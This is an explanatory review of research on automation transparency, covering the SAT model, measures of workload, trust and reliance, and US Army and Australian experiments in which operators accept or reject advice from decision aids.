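# Automation transparency and its effects on workload, trust and reliance

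## What automation transparency means and how its effects are measured

Automation transparency means showing the people who supervise an automated system what it is doing, why, what it predicts will happen next, and how certain that prediction is. The idea comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. It applies wherever software acts or gives advice but a person is responsible for the result, such as on a flight deck, in a reactor control room, or at a console where one operator directs several drones.

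Interest in transparency grew out of the difficulties people have in supervising automated systems. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Bhaskara (2017) notes that operators who manage many vehicles at once can lose track of the situation, rely too heavily on the software and let their own skills decay. Operators also struggle to work out why a complex system made a given decision, and may then doubt decisions that were sound. Showing them more of the system's workings might help, but experiments have had mixed results, partly because researchers define transparency differently and measure different things.

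### Definitions

Endsley, Bolte and Jones defined transparency in 2003 as "the understandability and predictability of the system". *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report on military work with AI, adopted that wording and divided the idea in two. Display transparency gives the operator "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system". Explainability provides, in retrospect, the logic and factors behind an action or recommendation. The report separates the two because a crew under time pressure can take in a display but seldom a long explanation. In fast work, explanations mostly improve the mental model (the person's working picture of how the system behaves) that the crew brings to the next situation.

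Bhaskara instead defines transparency as the operator's awareness of what the automation is doing and intends to do. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) treats it as a quality of the interface. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes a design principle of making the automation's inner workings observable, and Rajabiyazdi's *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* likewise describes openly disclosing complexity that would otherwise stay hidden. If transparency is the operator's understanding, a transparent display improves understanding by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Defining it as disclosure lets experimenters add or remove information and see what changes, which is what they do in practice.

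Engineers in some other fields, such as remote operation and computer networking, use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense. They mean that a technology is so unobtrusive that the user seems to deal directly with the task. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call this "seeing through" the automation, as opposed to "seeing into" it. To avoid confusion, they propose calling the "seeing into" kind "apparency", a term they credit to Sheridan and Verplank, but few others have adopted it.

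Skraaning and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of seeing-through design gone wrong. Its larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing than those of earlier 737s, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors, so it added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor registered too steep an angle. Boeing presumed that MCAS would never need human intervention, gave pilots no indication of when it was active and left it out of the crew manual. On Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, and the crews fought automation they could not understand. Skraaning and colleagues still see little reason to show drivers how electronic stability control works in cars, although it also acts silently, correcting a loss of traction while the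 driver brakes or steers. They expect that a thorough seeing-into design for advanced automation would almost certainly overload the operator.

### What a transparent display contains

The most widely used scheme for deciding what to disclose is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. They based it on Endsley's division of situation awareness into perceiving what is happening, comprehending it and projecting what comes next. Level 1 of the SAT model covers the automation's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints that shaped the plan. Level 3 covers projected outcomes, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in those projections.

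A hypothetical search for a missing kayaker illustrates the levels. The coastguard watch officer has two drones and a decision aid, which is automation that recommends an option for a person to accept or reject.

| Levels shown | What the officer reads |
|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: find the missing kayaker. Recommendation: send Drone B to the north inlet. |
| 1+2 | The same, and: Drone A is closer, but fog covers the inlet and Drone A has no thermal camera. |
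| 1+2+3 | The same, and: Drone B should arrive in 9 minutes and finish the search with 20 minutes of battery left. The wind is uncertain, and arrival could take 14 minutes. |

Suppose a fishing boat has just radioed that the fog has lifted. With Level 1 alone, the officer can accept the recommendation or redo the whole comparison herself. With Level 2, she sees that the plan was based on the fog, so she sends the closer drone. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the same mechanism, in which the software plans around a constraint that the operator knows from another source does not matter, and she can notice the error only because the software discloses its reasoning. Level 3 helps her decide whether to send one drone or both. If the kayaker has perhaps ten minutes left in cold water, an arrival time of between 9 and 14 minutes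 is a reason to send both.

Endsley's levels build on one another, since people cannot comprehend what they have not perceived. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that their levels need not. An operator in a hurry may do well enough with the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. Experimenters have nonetheless tended to add each level to the ones before it, as the table does, since the Army's early tests with robots and route planners (including Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*). As a result, when outcomes differ between Level 1 and Levels 1+2+3, researchers cannot tell whether the reasoning or the projection caused the difference.

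Uncertainty is hard to assign to a single level. In the SAT model it belongs to Level 3, but the National Academies committee, following Endsley and Jones, finds it at every stage: in the raw data (the fog report may be an hour old), in the interpretation of the data, in the projection and in the final choice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, put confidence information in a separate category, defined as the automation's own estimate of how likely its current advice is to be correct. This information overlaps with Level 3, but a figure such as "90%" does not by itself show how the automation reached its answer.

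Skraaning and colleagues go further and call the model's conceptual foundations weak. They also found that designers put different content under the same level number, sometimes within the laboratory that created the model. Results for "Level 2" in two experiments may therefore concern quite different information.

A slightly older model by Lyons, published in 2013 and summarised by Bhaskara, sorts the information by subject. Its robot-to-human transparency has four parts: the robot's purpose and how it generally works, its present task (including its progress, capabilities and tendency to make errors), the analysis behind its decisions, and its perception of its surroundings. The analytical part matters most when something has broken. For example, an operator who knows that a robot combines satellite images with ground sensors knows what to doubt if somebody has tampered with the sensors.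 Lyons also describes robot-of-human transparency, which covers how the robot and operator divide the work and the robot's estimate of the operator's condition, such as fatigue.

### Competing predictions

According to *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions*, extra information takes effort to process but can also spare people guesswork and calculation, so it could raise or lower workload, the mental effort that a task demands. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information unless the software took over some computation, such as working out the chance of success. In the coastguard case, the officer with the fullest display reads several times as many words but need not look up which drone carries a thermal camera or estimate a flight time. This saves her work if she used to verify every recommendation, but only adds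 reading if she used to accept them without checking.

Predictions about trust, a person's attitude that the automation will help them reach their goal, are also mixed. Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency always to raise trust, since a display that reveals a system to be unreliable should lower it. They hoped for calibrated trust, Lee and See's term for trust that matches how reliable the automation is in the situation at hand. Calibration should reduce two errors that Parasuraman and Riley named in 1997, misuse (here, accepting wrong advice) and disuse (rejecting correct advice).

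But people also form trust in ways that have little to do with evidence of reliability. The National Academies committee draws on Lee and See's account, in which trust can come from analysing the system's reasoning, from its resemblance to something familiar (an aid that uses a pilot's vocabulary gains some of a pilot's credibility), or from feeling safe and well treated. A polished rationale can build trust in the second and third ways whatever it contains, so on this account transparency raises trust in bad advice as well as good. The committee warns that explanations can encourage over-reliance even when they add nothing meaningful.

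It is also disputed whether listing an aid's reasons leads operators to check them. If it does, the officer compares the reasons with what she knows and notices that the fog report is stale. But according to theories of supervisory monitoring reviewed by Tatasciore and colleagues, people attend to information in proportion to the value they expect from it, so an operator whose aid is usually right expects little from studying its reasons. She may accept a recommendation because it comes with reasons, without examining them, even though wrong recommendations come with reasons too.

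### Measuring awareness, workload and trust

Researchers usually measure situation awareness with probe questions. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at unannounced moments, blanks the screens, asks about the situation and scores the answers against the simulator's record. The officer might have to say where Drone B is, why the aid preferred it and whether it will finish before dark, one question for each of Endsley's levels. The scores are objective, but they depend partly on memory, and freezing interrupts the work. Scores also depend on what the questions cover. A display that lists the aid's reasons should help people answer questions about those reasons, but doing so is not by itself evidence that they know more about the inlet, the weather or the kayaker.

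Researchers have no such record to check workload against. The most common measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their effort, their frustration and how well they think they performed. Some studies report only the combined score, which can hide an effect on a single scale such as effort, while others report the scales separately. Single ratings are quicker. Tatasciore and colleagues had people rate their workload from 1 to 10 within five seconds of each decision, which captures moment-to-moment changes but cannot separate time pressure from mental demand. Pupil size and heart rate can be measured without asking the operator anything, but light also changes pupil size and physical movement changes heart rate. Researchers also measure performance on a second task, on the assumption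 that it reflects how much attention the main task leaves over.

Lower workload is not always better. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes an inverted U, in which performance is best at moderate workload and worse when people are bored or overloaded. Decision time is also ambiguous, because an operator who decides faster may have understood the recommendation sooner or may have stopped checking it.

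Trust questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements about the system, such as that they can depend on it. Tatasciore and colleagues used an adapted version with six items on a five-point scale, which participants completed after each block of trials. The score reflects an attitude averaged over many recommendations, so it cannot show calibration, which is whether trust rises and falls with the quality of each recommendation. A rise from 3.0 to 3.5 improves calibration if operators had trusted the aid too little, but worsens it if they had trusted the aid too much.

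Reliance means accepting an automated system's advice or leaving a task to it. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that it depends not only on trust but also on the risk of the decision and on how well the person could do the job unaided. A sceptical officer handling six emergencies at once may accept all of the aid's advice because she has no time to do otherwise. An expert who trusts the aid may still ignore it because she is quicker alone. A finding of higher trust therefore does not show that people relied on the automation more, or that they relied on it better.

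### Measuring reliance

Experimenters can measure reliance on a decision aid directly because they know which recommendations were right. Chen and colleagues use terms from signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people tell signals from noise. Accepting correct advice is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss (disuse). Accepting wrong advice is a false alarm (misuse), and rejecting it is a correct rejection. They also include a case where the operator rejects wrong advice but makes another wrong choice, which cannot happen when there are only two options and one is right.

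The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the remainder. Two statistics combine them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.50 becomes 0, 0.85 becomes about 1.04 and 0.30 becomes about −0.52. The theory assumes that each recommendation seems more or less sound to the operator, and that correct recommendations seem sounder on average than wrong ones. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Response bias, c, measures how sound a recommendation must seem before the operator accepts it. At zero the operator favours neither answer, and at negative values the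 operator leans towards accepting. Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, researchers adjust those rates slightly. Tatasciore and colleagues, for example, replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of recommendations of that kind (correct or wrong).

A hypothetical operator sees 100 recommendations, 80 correct and 20 wrong. Without transparency, she accepts 68 of the correct ones and rejects 14 of the wrong ones. Her hit rate is 0.85 and her false acceptance rate is 0.30, so d′ is 1.04 + 0.52, or about 1.56, and c is −½(1.04 − 0.52), or about −0.26. The second row of the table gives her results with a transparent display, and the third shows another way her behaviour could have changed.

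| Condition | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without transparency | 68 | 14 | 82% | 1.56 | −0.26 |
| With transparency | 74 | 14 | 88% | 1.96 | −0.46 |
| Agreeing more, discerning no better | 74 | 11 | 85% | 1.57 | −0.66 |

With transparency the operator is more accurate, more sensitive and more inclined to agree, but she catches no more of the aid's errors. Her accuracy improves only because of reduced disuse, meaning that she rejects less of the aid's correct advice. Accuracy alone is misleading. In the third row, the operator is no better than before at telling good advice from bad, but her accuracy still rises by three points because she agrees more often and most of the advice is good. Accepting every recommendation without reading it would have given 80% accuracy.

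An operator can be right to lean towards accepting advice. When advice is correct four times in five and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, an operator with a d′ of 1.56 makes the fewest mistakes with c at about −0.89, a much stronger leaning towards acceptance than any in the table. In safety-critical work, however, the two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. Transparency cuts the operator's mistakes by a third, from 18 to 12. But if accepting wrong advice does ten times the harm of rejecting correct advice, total harm falls by only about 8%, from 72 units to 66, because the six wrong acceptances remain.

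Correct rejections are also the hardest of these quantities to measure. With 20 wrong recommendations, one operator's correct rejection rate has a standard error of about ten percentage points, compared with about four for her hit rate. A more reliable aid makes the estimate less precise because it gives her fewer errors to catch. Tatasciore and colleagues made their aid wrong a quarter of the time, partly to collect enough cases. This makes the task less realistic, because people who expect one recommendation in four to be wrong have more reason to check than a crew whose system almost never fails.

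## United States Army experiments with robots and route planners

The Army Research Laboratory began testing the SAT model soon after proposing it. From 2014 its researchers, many of them working with the University of Central Florida, ran simulator experiments on a robot that travels with an infantry squad, software that plans missions for unmanned vehicles, and software that reroutes a convoy. The tasks were military, but the participants in the squad-robot and convoy experiments were young adults recruited through a university, most of them students.

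### A robot that travels with a squad

Boyce and colleagues were interested in a small display that a soldier could wear to see the state of a ground robot moving with the squad. In their experiment, published in 2015, 45 college students watched an icon of the robot move along a fixed path on a desktop screen and answered questions. The students could not steer or overrule the robot, so the experiment measured awareness, trust and workload but not reliance.

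Three groups of 15 participants each saw a different display. The basic display had four icons for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications, each coloured green, yellow or red. The second added coloured zones to the map for shelling, communications and terrain. For example, a red communications zone meant jamming and a green one meant a clear signal. The zones represented the robot's reasoning, because they showed why one of its resources had fallen. The fullest display also faded the uncertain zones and added a second set of icons for the predicted state of each resource at the end of the route.

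Boyce and colleagues tested awareness with eight questions, each asked 18 times. Three concerned hazard zones, which the group with the basic display could not see. When asked why the robot's resources had dropped, that group scored 31%, the group with zones scored 86%, and the group with the fullest display scored 79%. The researchers left the three questions out of the comparison of all groups because they considered them unfair, and dropped a fourth for statistical reasons. On the other four, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%.

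A combined test of those four questions found a difference between the groups (p = 0.014, where p is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the displays made no difference, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.05 significant). When Boyce and colleagues compared the groups on each question separately, no difference was significant. The combined test responds to any difference in the pattern of answers, including one group doing better on one question and worse on another, so its result does not support their prediction that awareness would rise with each level. The averages trend slightly in the opposite direction.

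Other researchers usually cite this experiment for its result on trust. The students filled in an 11-item trust questionnaire before and after the task. Scores rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in the group with status and reasoning, and fell slightly in the other two groups, from 54.6 to 52.7 with the basic display and from 61.5 to 60.1 with the fullest. The difference in these changes was just significant (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed significantly. The group with the fullest display began with more trust than the reasoning group had at the end, and the two finished within a point of each other. A second before-and-after questionnaire, about trust in robots, showed no such pattern (p = 0.68). With 15 people in each group, a few unusual individuals could produce a three-point change.

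Boyce and colleagues also asked the students which part of the display they had found useful. With the basic display, 14 of 15 named the status icons, and with reasoning added, 11 of 15 named the zones. With the fullest display, 12 of 15 named the status icons, and nobody named the predictions or the uncertainty shading. The researchers had seen the same pattern in other work at their laboratory, where people planning routes with a lot of information relied on the basics. Workload did not differ between the groups either, but there was little reason for it to rise if most people ignored the additions. Boyce and colleagues describe the study as better suited to serve as a pilot.

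Selkowitz and colleagues followed it in 2016 with a more complex version of the task, which Bhaskara summarises. Participants now also had to spot a target object in the surroundings, and the simulation paused whenever the robot met an obstacle so that the experimenters could ask SAGAT questions. The study used four displays instead of three because it separated predictions from uncertainty. Red blocks showed the robot's predicted use of a resource, from one block for a little to three for a lot. In the fullest display, half-transparent blocks marked possible but uncertain usage, and a larger, fainter area surrounded any hazard whose position was uncertain.

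People did best with the display that included predictions but not uncertainty. They answered more questions about the robot's reasoning correctly than people who saw its reasons alone. They also answered more questions about projected outcomes correctly, and trusted the robot more, than people with either of the simpler displays. All four groups did equally well on questions about the robot's current status, and their overall workload ratings did not differ. Showing the reasons alone did not improve scores, even on questions about reasoning. Predictions may give people a use for the reasons by showing them the consequences of the robot's choice.

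The data are not strong enough to support Bhaskara's reading of the weaker results with uncertainty as evidence that operators can receive too much information. Scores with the fullest display did not differ significantly from those with any other display, including the one that did best. Adding uncertainty may have reduced awareness and trust slightly, or it may have had no effect while chance variation moved the scores below the threshold for significance. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, conclude more cautiously that trust did not increase further when the interface showed uncertainty.

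### A planner for unmanned vehicles

Having participants watch a robot is a poor test of whether transparency improves decisions. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants make decisions. Researchers usually cite this study for the claim that transparency improves accuracy without increasing workload. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a series of missions. For each mission, a decision aid recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative. Participants chose between them based on the commander's intent, the vehicles' speed and capabilities, and their sensor coverage. Before each mission, they received four intelligence messages, only two of which were relevant.

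Every participant used all three displays. The simplest showed the plan without reasons. The next added a text box and a wheel whose wedges showed, by size and colour, how factors such as speed and coverage had affected the recommendation. The most detailed made the uncertain wedges and vehicle icons transparent and added statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". According to Bhaskara, participants accepted and rejected the aid's advice at the rates below. The d′ and c values are approximate because they are calculated from these group averages.

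| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 | −0.2 |

Showing reasons reduced acceptance of wrong advice and rejection of correct advice by similar amounts. Adding statements of uncertainty raised the correct rejection rate by another 14 points but hardly changed how often people accepted correct advice, so the statements did not simply make people more sceptical. Across the three displays, sensitivity more than doubled while the bias towards acceptance barely changed, which is the result that designers of transparent displays want.

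Neither decision time nor NASA-TLX workload differed between the displays. Each participant used all three, so, unlike in the squad robot experiment, differences between individuals did not blur the comparison. Participants trusted the aid's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the plan alone, even though they rejected more of its wrong advice. Their trust in the aid's analysis of information did not change. Mercado and colleagues had expected this because the information supporting the recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong.

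This last design choice limits how far the result applies. The participants could treat every stated reason as true and look for what the aid had overlooked or weighed badly. In the field, software also goes wrong because a sensor fails or a map is out of date, and then the displayed reasons are wrong too. An operator who has learned to trust those reasons may find such an error harder to catch with a transparent display than without one. Mercado and colleagues' experiment does not show how often that would happen.

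Their fullest display included uncertainty but no separate prediction of the plan's outcome, while Selkowitz and colleagues' third display included a prediction but no uncertainty. Both count as Level 3 of the SAT model, which is an example of the problem Skraaning and colleagues complained about. Stowers and colleagues separated prediction from uncertainty in a planner for defending a base. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) set out to measure performance, response time, workload and trust calibration in that task.

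Bhaskara describes the displays from a 2016 version of the work. Even the simplest included reasoning. It showed how much weight the planner gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, and gave a short reason for each plan, such as that one of the vehicles was the fastest. The next display added each plan's projected success on those four measures, with a sentence on what to expect. The fullest added uncertainties and the assumptions the planner made because of them. For example, if the length of a search was uncertain, the planner might assume that the vehicles would find the missing man quickly.

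People accepted correct advice most often with the fullest display and least often with reasoning alone, but Bhaskara notes that Stowers and colleagues did not report whether these differences were statistically significant. Participants rated the display with projections most usable and the one with uncertainty least usable. In the conference paper *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which tested a vehicle-management interface built on the SAT model, usability also appeared to fall when the display showed uncertainty, while performance and reliance on key parts of the interface rose. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, found that transparency helped performance, usability and trust overall, but that showing uncertainty might lower usability and trust.

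In these reports, showing uncertainty made people like and trust the planner less, while their decisions held up or improved. This may do no harm, since someone who learns that a plan depends on finding a man quickly ought to trust the plan a little less. It would be a problem if operators disliked the display enough to switch it off, but a short experiment with assigned displays cannot test that.

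Separating projections from uncertainty also solved only part of the problem with cumulative levels. Stowers and colleagues had no display with the plan alone, so they could not measure what the reasons contributed. They added uncertainty only to a display that already contained projections, so they could not tell whether it would help operators who saw no projections. They also could not tell whether operators would do as well without the reasons, given only the plan, its projected outcome and its uncertainty. None of these experiments tested the shorter display that Chen and colleagues had suggested for operators in a hurry, with only the proposed action and its projected outcome.

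### An adviser that reroutes a convoy

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied complacency, in which a person stops checking the software and just agrees with it. They measured complacency by counting how often people accepted wrong advice.

Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles, one of them carrying the participant, through a simulated city. Icons on a map marked possible trouble along the route, such as dense fog or heavy traffic, and messages from a commander confirmed or ruled it out. When the convoy came near one of these places, a program called RoboLeader suggested a detour, which the participant accepted or rejected. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered the commander's questions, and a message of some kind arrived about every 30 seconds. After an hour and a half of training, each person completed three missions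 with a total of 18 suggestions. Twelve were right, and six were wrong because the commander had already reported the road clear.

Wright and colleagues varied only RoboLeader's message. One group read only that it recommended a change of path. A second group also read the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third group read the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. All the added material concerns reasoning, so the three messages do not correspond to the three levels of the SAT model. Sixty people completed the experiment, 20 in each group. The table gives the group averages and, again, approximate values of d′ and c calculated from them.

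| | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| d′ | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| c | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Decision time (seconds) | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Trust score (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Time pressure, NASA-TLX | 55.5 | 61.8 | 45.8 |
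| Frustration, NASA-TLX | 49.3 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The benefit of giving a reason is clear even with groups this small. People who saw a reason accepted about a third as many wrong suggestions as people who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.001). They rejected slightly more correct suggestions, but that difference could easily be chance. Individual results varied widely. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six had seen no reasons, while 15 of the 17 who accepted none had seen them. Since every group could see the icons on the map, the reason probably gave people little new information. It may have helped by identifying the one report they needed to compare with the commander's messages.

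When the message also gave the age of the report, wrong acceptances more than doubled (p = 0.016). This finding is the basis for the claim that some transparency reduces complacency and more brings it back. Wright and colleagues offer two explanations, that the extra information overwhelmed people and that it was ambiguous. The evidence counts against overload. The addition was a few words long, and the people who read it reported less time pressure and frustration than the other groups, although these differences were not significant after correction for testing six workload scales. They spotted as many threats as the other groups. They also answered more of the commander's questions about their surroundings correctly than the group given only the reason, and they scored highest of the three groups on questions about what would happen next.

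Ambiguity fits the results better, because an operator who reads that a fog report is an hour old still has to decide whether an hour is a long time for fog. Mercado and colleagues' participants could tell which part of the plan to doubt, because they read that fog might affect a vehicle's speed. Showing the report's age may also have made RoboLeader look more thorough than it was, which Lee and See say can be enough to raise trust. The group that saw the age trusted RoboLeader more than the group that saw only the reason (p = 0.029). It also accepted more than twice as many of RoboLeader's mistakes, and the group with the lowest trust score made the best decisions.

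It is also unclear whether all this agreement was complacency. Participants knew nothing about hazards on the suggested detour, but Wright and colleagues had told them that it was at least as safe as the original road. Someone who had missed or forgotten the commander's message therefore had a sensible reason to accept, and a needless detour put nobody in danger. The researchers note that earlier work with RoboLeader could not determine whether people agreed because they had stopped paying attention or because they knew too little to overrule it.

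They hoped decision times would help distinguish the two, because they assumed that a quick answer involves less thought. Overall, the groups took about the same time to decide. When they accepted wrong advice, people given the reason took 6.1 seconds on average, compared with 8.0 seconds for people given only the recommendation (p = 0.032). By that measure, the group given the reason put the least thought into its mistakes, though it was the most careful group. But only 11 people in that group accepted any wrong advice, and they may simply have found the stated reason convincing. The times are also weak evidence about decisions under pressure, because the simulation paused from the moment a participant acknowledged a suggestion until they decided.

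In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about hazards on both routes. The adviser's reasons now had little effect on how often participants accepted wrong advice. Showing the age of the report still seemed to do harm, with worse performance and shorter decision times, and individual differences between participants mattered more than before. The two experiments together suggest that an adviser's reasons help most when the operator has few other ways to check its advice. Operators may also benefit from better information about the situation itself, which Wright and colleagues concluded may offset some of the harm from ambiguous reasoning.

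Bhaskara reviews an earlier pair of route-planning experiments, which Wright and colleagues published in 2015. Participants chose among three routes for a squad of soldiers and tried to use as few resources as possible. The basic display coloured each route by the resources it would use, the next explained this resource use with text and a bar graph, and the fullest also showed how each choice would affect the whole mission. In the first experiment, the displays made no difference to the resources people used. The second experiment added a robot that needed fuel and battery power. People with the basic display used the most fuel, people with the explanations alone used the least, and people who also saw the predictions fell in between. Battery use did not differ. Participants with either of the richer displays spent longer at each checkpoint, perhaps because they were reading the extra information.

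### Whether the additions were free

Chen, Barnes and colleagues concluded that the benefits of transparency "do not have to be associated with higher levels of operator workload", which is a weaker claim than saying transparency adds no workload. The evidence is a series of comparisons in which NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly. Such a result can mean either that workload stayed the same or that the experiment was too small to detect the change.

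In Boyce and colleagues' squad-robot experiment, average workload was 38.1 with the basic display and 41.4 with the fullest. Each group had 15 people, and the standard deviations within groups were 16 to 18 points. From these figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 16, so the fullest display might have made the task noticeably easier or considerably harder. To support a claim that the fullest display adds no workload, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large an increase would matter, then show that the whole interval lies below it.

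The convoy experiment was larger, but its groups were also too small to reliably detect moderate differences. Wright and colleagues calculated that 60 participants gave them an 83% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect. A comparison of two groups of 20, however, has an 80% chance of finding a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations, or roughly 15 points if workload scores vary as much as they did with the squad robot. The eye-tracking measures of effort, including pupil size, came from only 12 people in each group.

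Performance on the second task is better evidence because it does not depend on people judging their own effort. Participants in the convoy experiment spotted an average of 44.5 threats with the recommendation alone and 45.1 when they also saw the reason. They raised fewer false alarms with the reason (16.4) than without it (20.8, p = 0.033). If reading the reason had taken much attention away from the cameras, they should have spotted fewer threats and raised more false alarms. But the results are still compatible with a loss of up to about seven threats in 45.

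In the convoy experiment, RoboLeader was right two times in three in every mission and for every group, which limits what the results show about trust. The experiment does not show whether people would still read the explanation after weeks with software that is almost always right. It also could not fully test calibrated trust, because RoboLeader's reliability never changed during a mission.

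## Australian experiments with an unmanned-vehicle adviser

The aid that Mercado and colleagues tested sometimes recommended the wrong plan, but the supporting information it displayed was always accurate. Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia, working with the Defence Science and Technology Group, has since built a task in which the displayed reasons can be wrong too. The group has used versions of it in about ten experiments. Participants choose one of two unmanned vehicles for each mission, with advice from a decision aid called the Recommender.

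### The task and its displays

On each mission, participants see a map with a search area and two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. Each vehicle has scores for how long it needs to reach the area, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it will use, and lower scores are better. A separate window gives the weight of each score as a percentage. The map also has four symbols for conditions such as rain or a thunderstorm. A symbol changes one of a vehicle's scores by a stated amount, but only if it is on that vehicle's route. Participants must adjust the scores, work out which vehicle is better on each one, and choose the vehicle whose advantages carry more weight.

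In the hypothetical mission below, a thunderstorm on Vehicle 1's route adds 10 to its fuel score.

| Score | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Better vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 45% | 20 | 26 | Vehicle 1 |
| Detectability | 45% | 30 | 25 | Vehicle 2 |
| Fuel | 10% | 40 + 10 = 50 | 46 | Vehicle 2 |

Vehicle 2 is the right choice because it is better on scores that carry 55% of the weight. If the Recommender does not account for the storm, it rates Vehicle 1 better on fuel and proposes Vehicle 1 as Plan A and Vehicle 2 as Plan B. Missions with two equal weights are harder than those with weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, where the participant needs to compare only one score.

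Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, describe the two displays that the group usually compares. The low-transparency display adds little to the recommendation. It is a table with larger rows for the scores that the Recommender gave more weight. The high-transparency display also labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each score and shows the scores in bar graphs, one per score, with a green outline around the better bar. Above the bars are symbols for the conditions that the Recommender took into account and the amounts it added or subtracted.

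In the hypothetical mission, a participant with the high-transparency display can find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map. The map shows a storm on Vehicle 1's route, but the fuel graph has no storm symbol, and Vehicle 1's bar is still at 40 with a green outline. The Recommender can also include a condition but miscalculate its effect. The storm symbol would then appear above the bar, but with, say, 4 added instead of 10. With the low-transparency display, the participant can find either mistake only by working out the mission herself.

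Some of the Recommender's mistakes are harmless. For example, if the storm added only 4, Vehicle 1 would still use less fuel, so overlooking the storm would not change the advice. The researchers include such missions so that participants cannot rely on choosing Plan B whenever they notice a mistake.

Both displays show the map, the weights, the vehicles' original scores and a written list of conditions, so the high-transparency display adds only the Recommender's reasoning. The squad-robot display, by contrast, gave some students hazard zones the others could not see. The group equates the low display with Level 1 of the SAT model and the high display with Levels 1, 2 and 3, arguing that the adjusted scores project what will happen if the participant follows the advice. But the high display gives no uncertainty, and its projections are also the steps by which the Recommender reached its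 advice, so in practice comparing the two displays mostly tests the effect of showing reasoning.

The participants are mostly students. They watch about 20 minutes of instruction on doing the task by hand, practise on 20 missions and then learn how the Recommender works. In the experiments since 2023, they have typically completed 120 to 200 missions with it, each with a time limit of 24 to 60 seconds, and received course credit or pay and a small bonus for good performance.

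### The first two experiments

According to a 2024 summary by Tatasciore and colleagues, the first study in the series, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, found that increased transparency made participants more inclined to accept the advice, less likely to reject wrong advice and less able to tell right advice from wrong. The reduced ability to tell them apart, measured by d′, is more serious than the increased tendency to accept advice.

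In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) studied how often people check advice when a mistake is costly. They used financial incentives to make some missions riskier than others. Participants could verify the Recommender's advice with a calculator, but each use cost them money. One group had a more transparent display than the other.

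On high-risk missions, participants used the calculator more, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. They also took longer than on low-risk missions, but this difference disappeared with more transparency. More transparency also reduced their use of the calculator, but it did not make their decisions more accurate or change their workload.

Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, which is reasonable if the display already gave participants the information they would otherwise have got by checking. But the reduction is hard to reconcile with the hope that transparency encourages people to examine advice more closely. In this experiment, higher stakes led participants to reject more wrong advice, while transparency led them to check less without improving their decisions.

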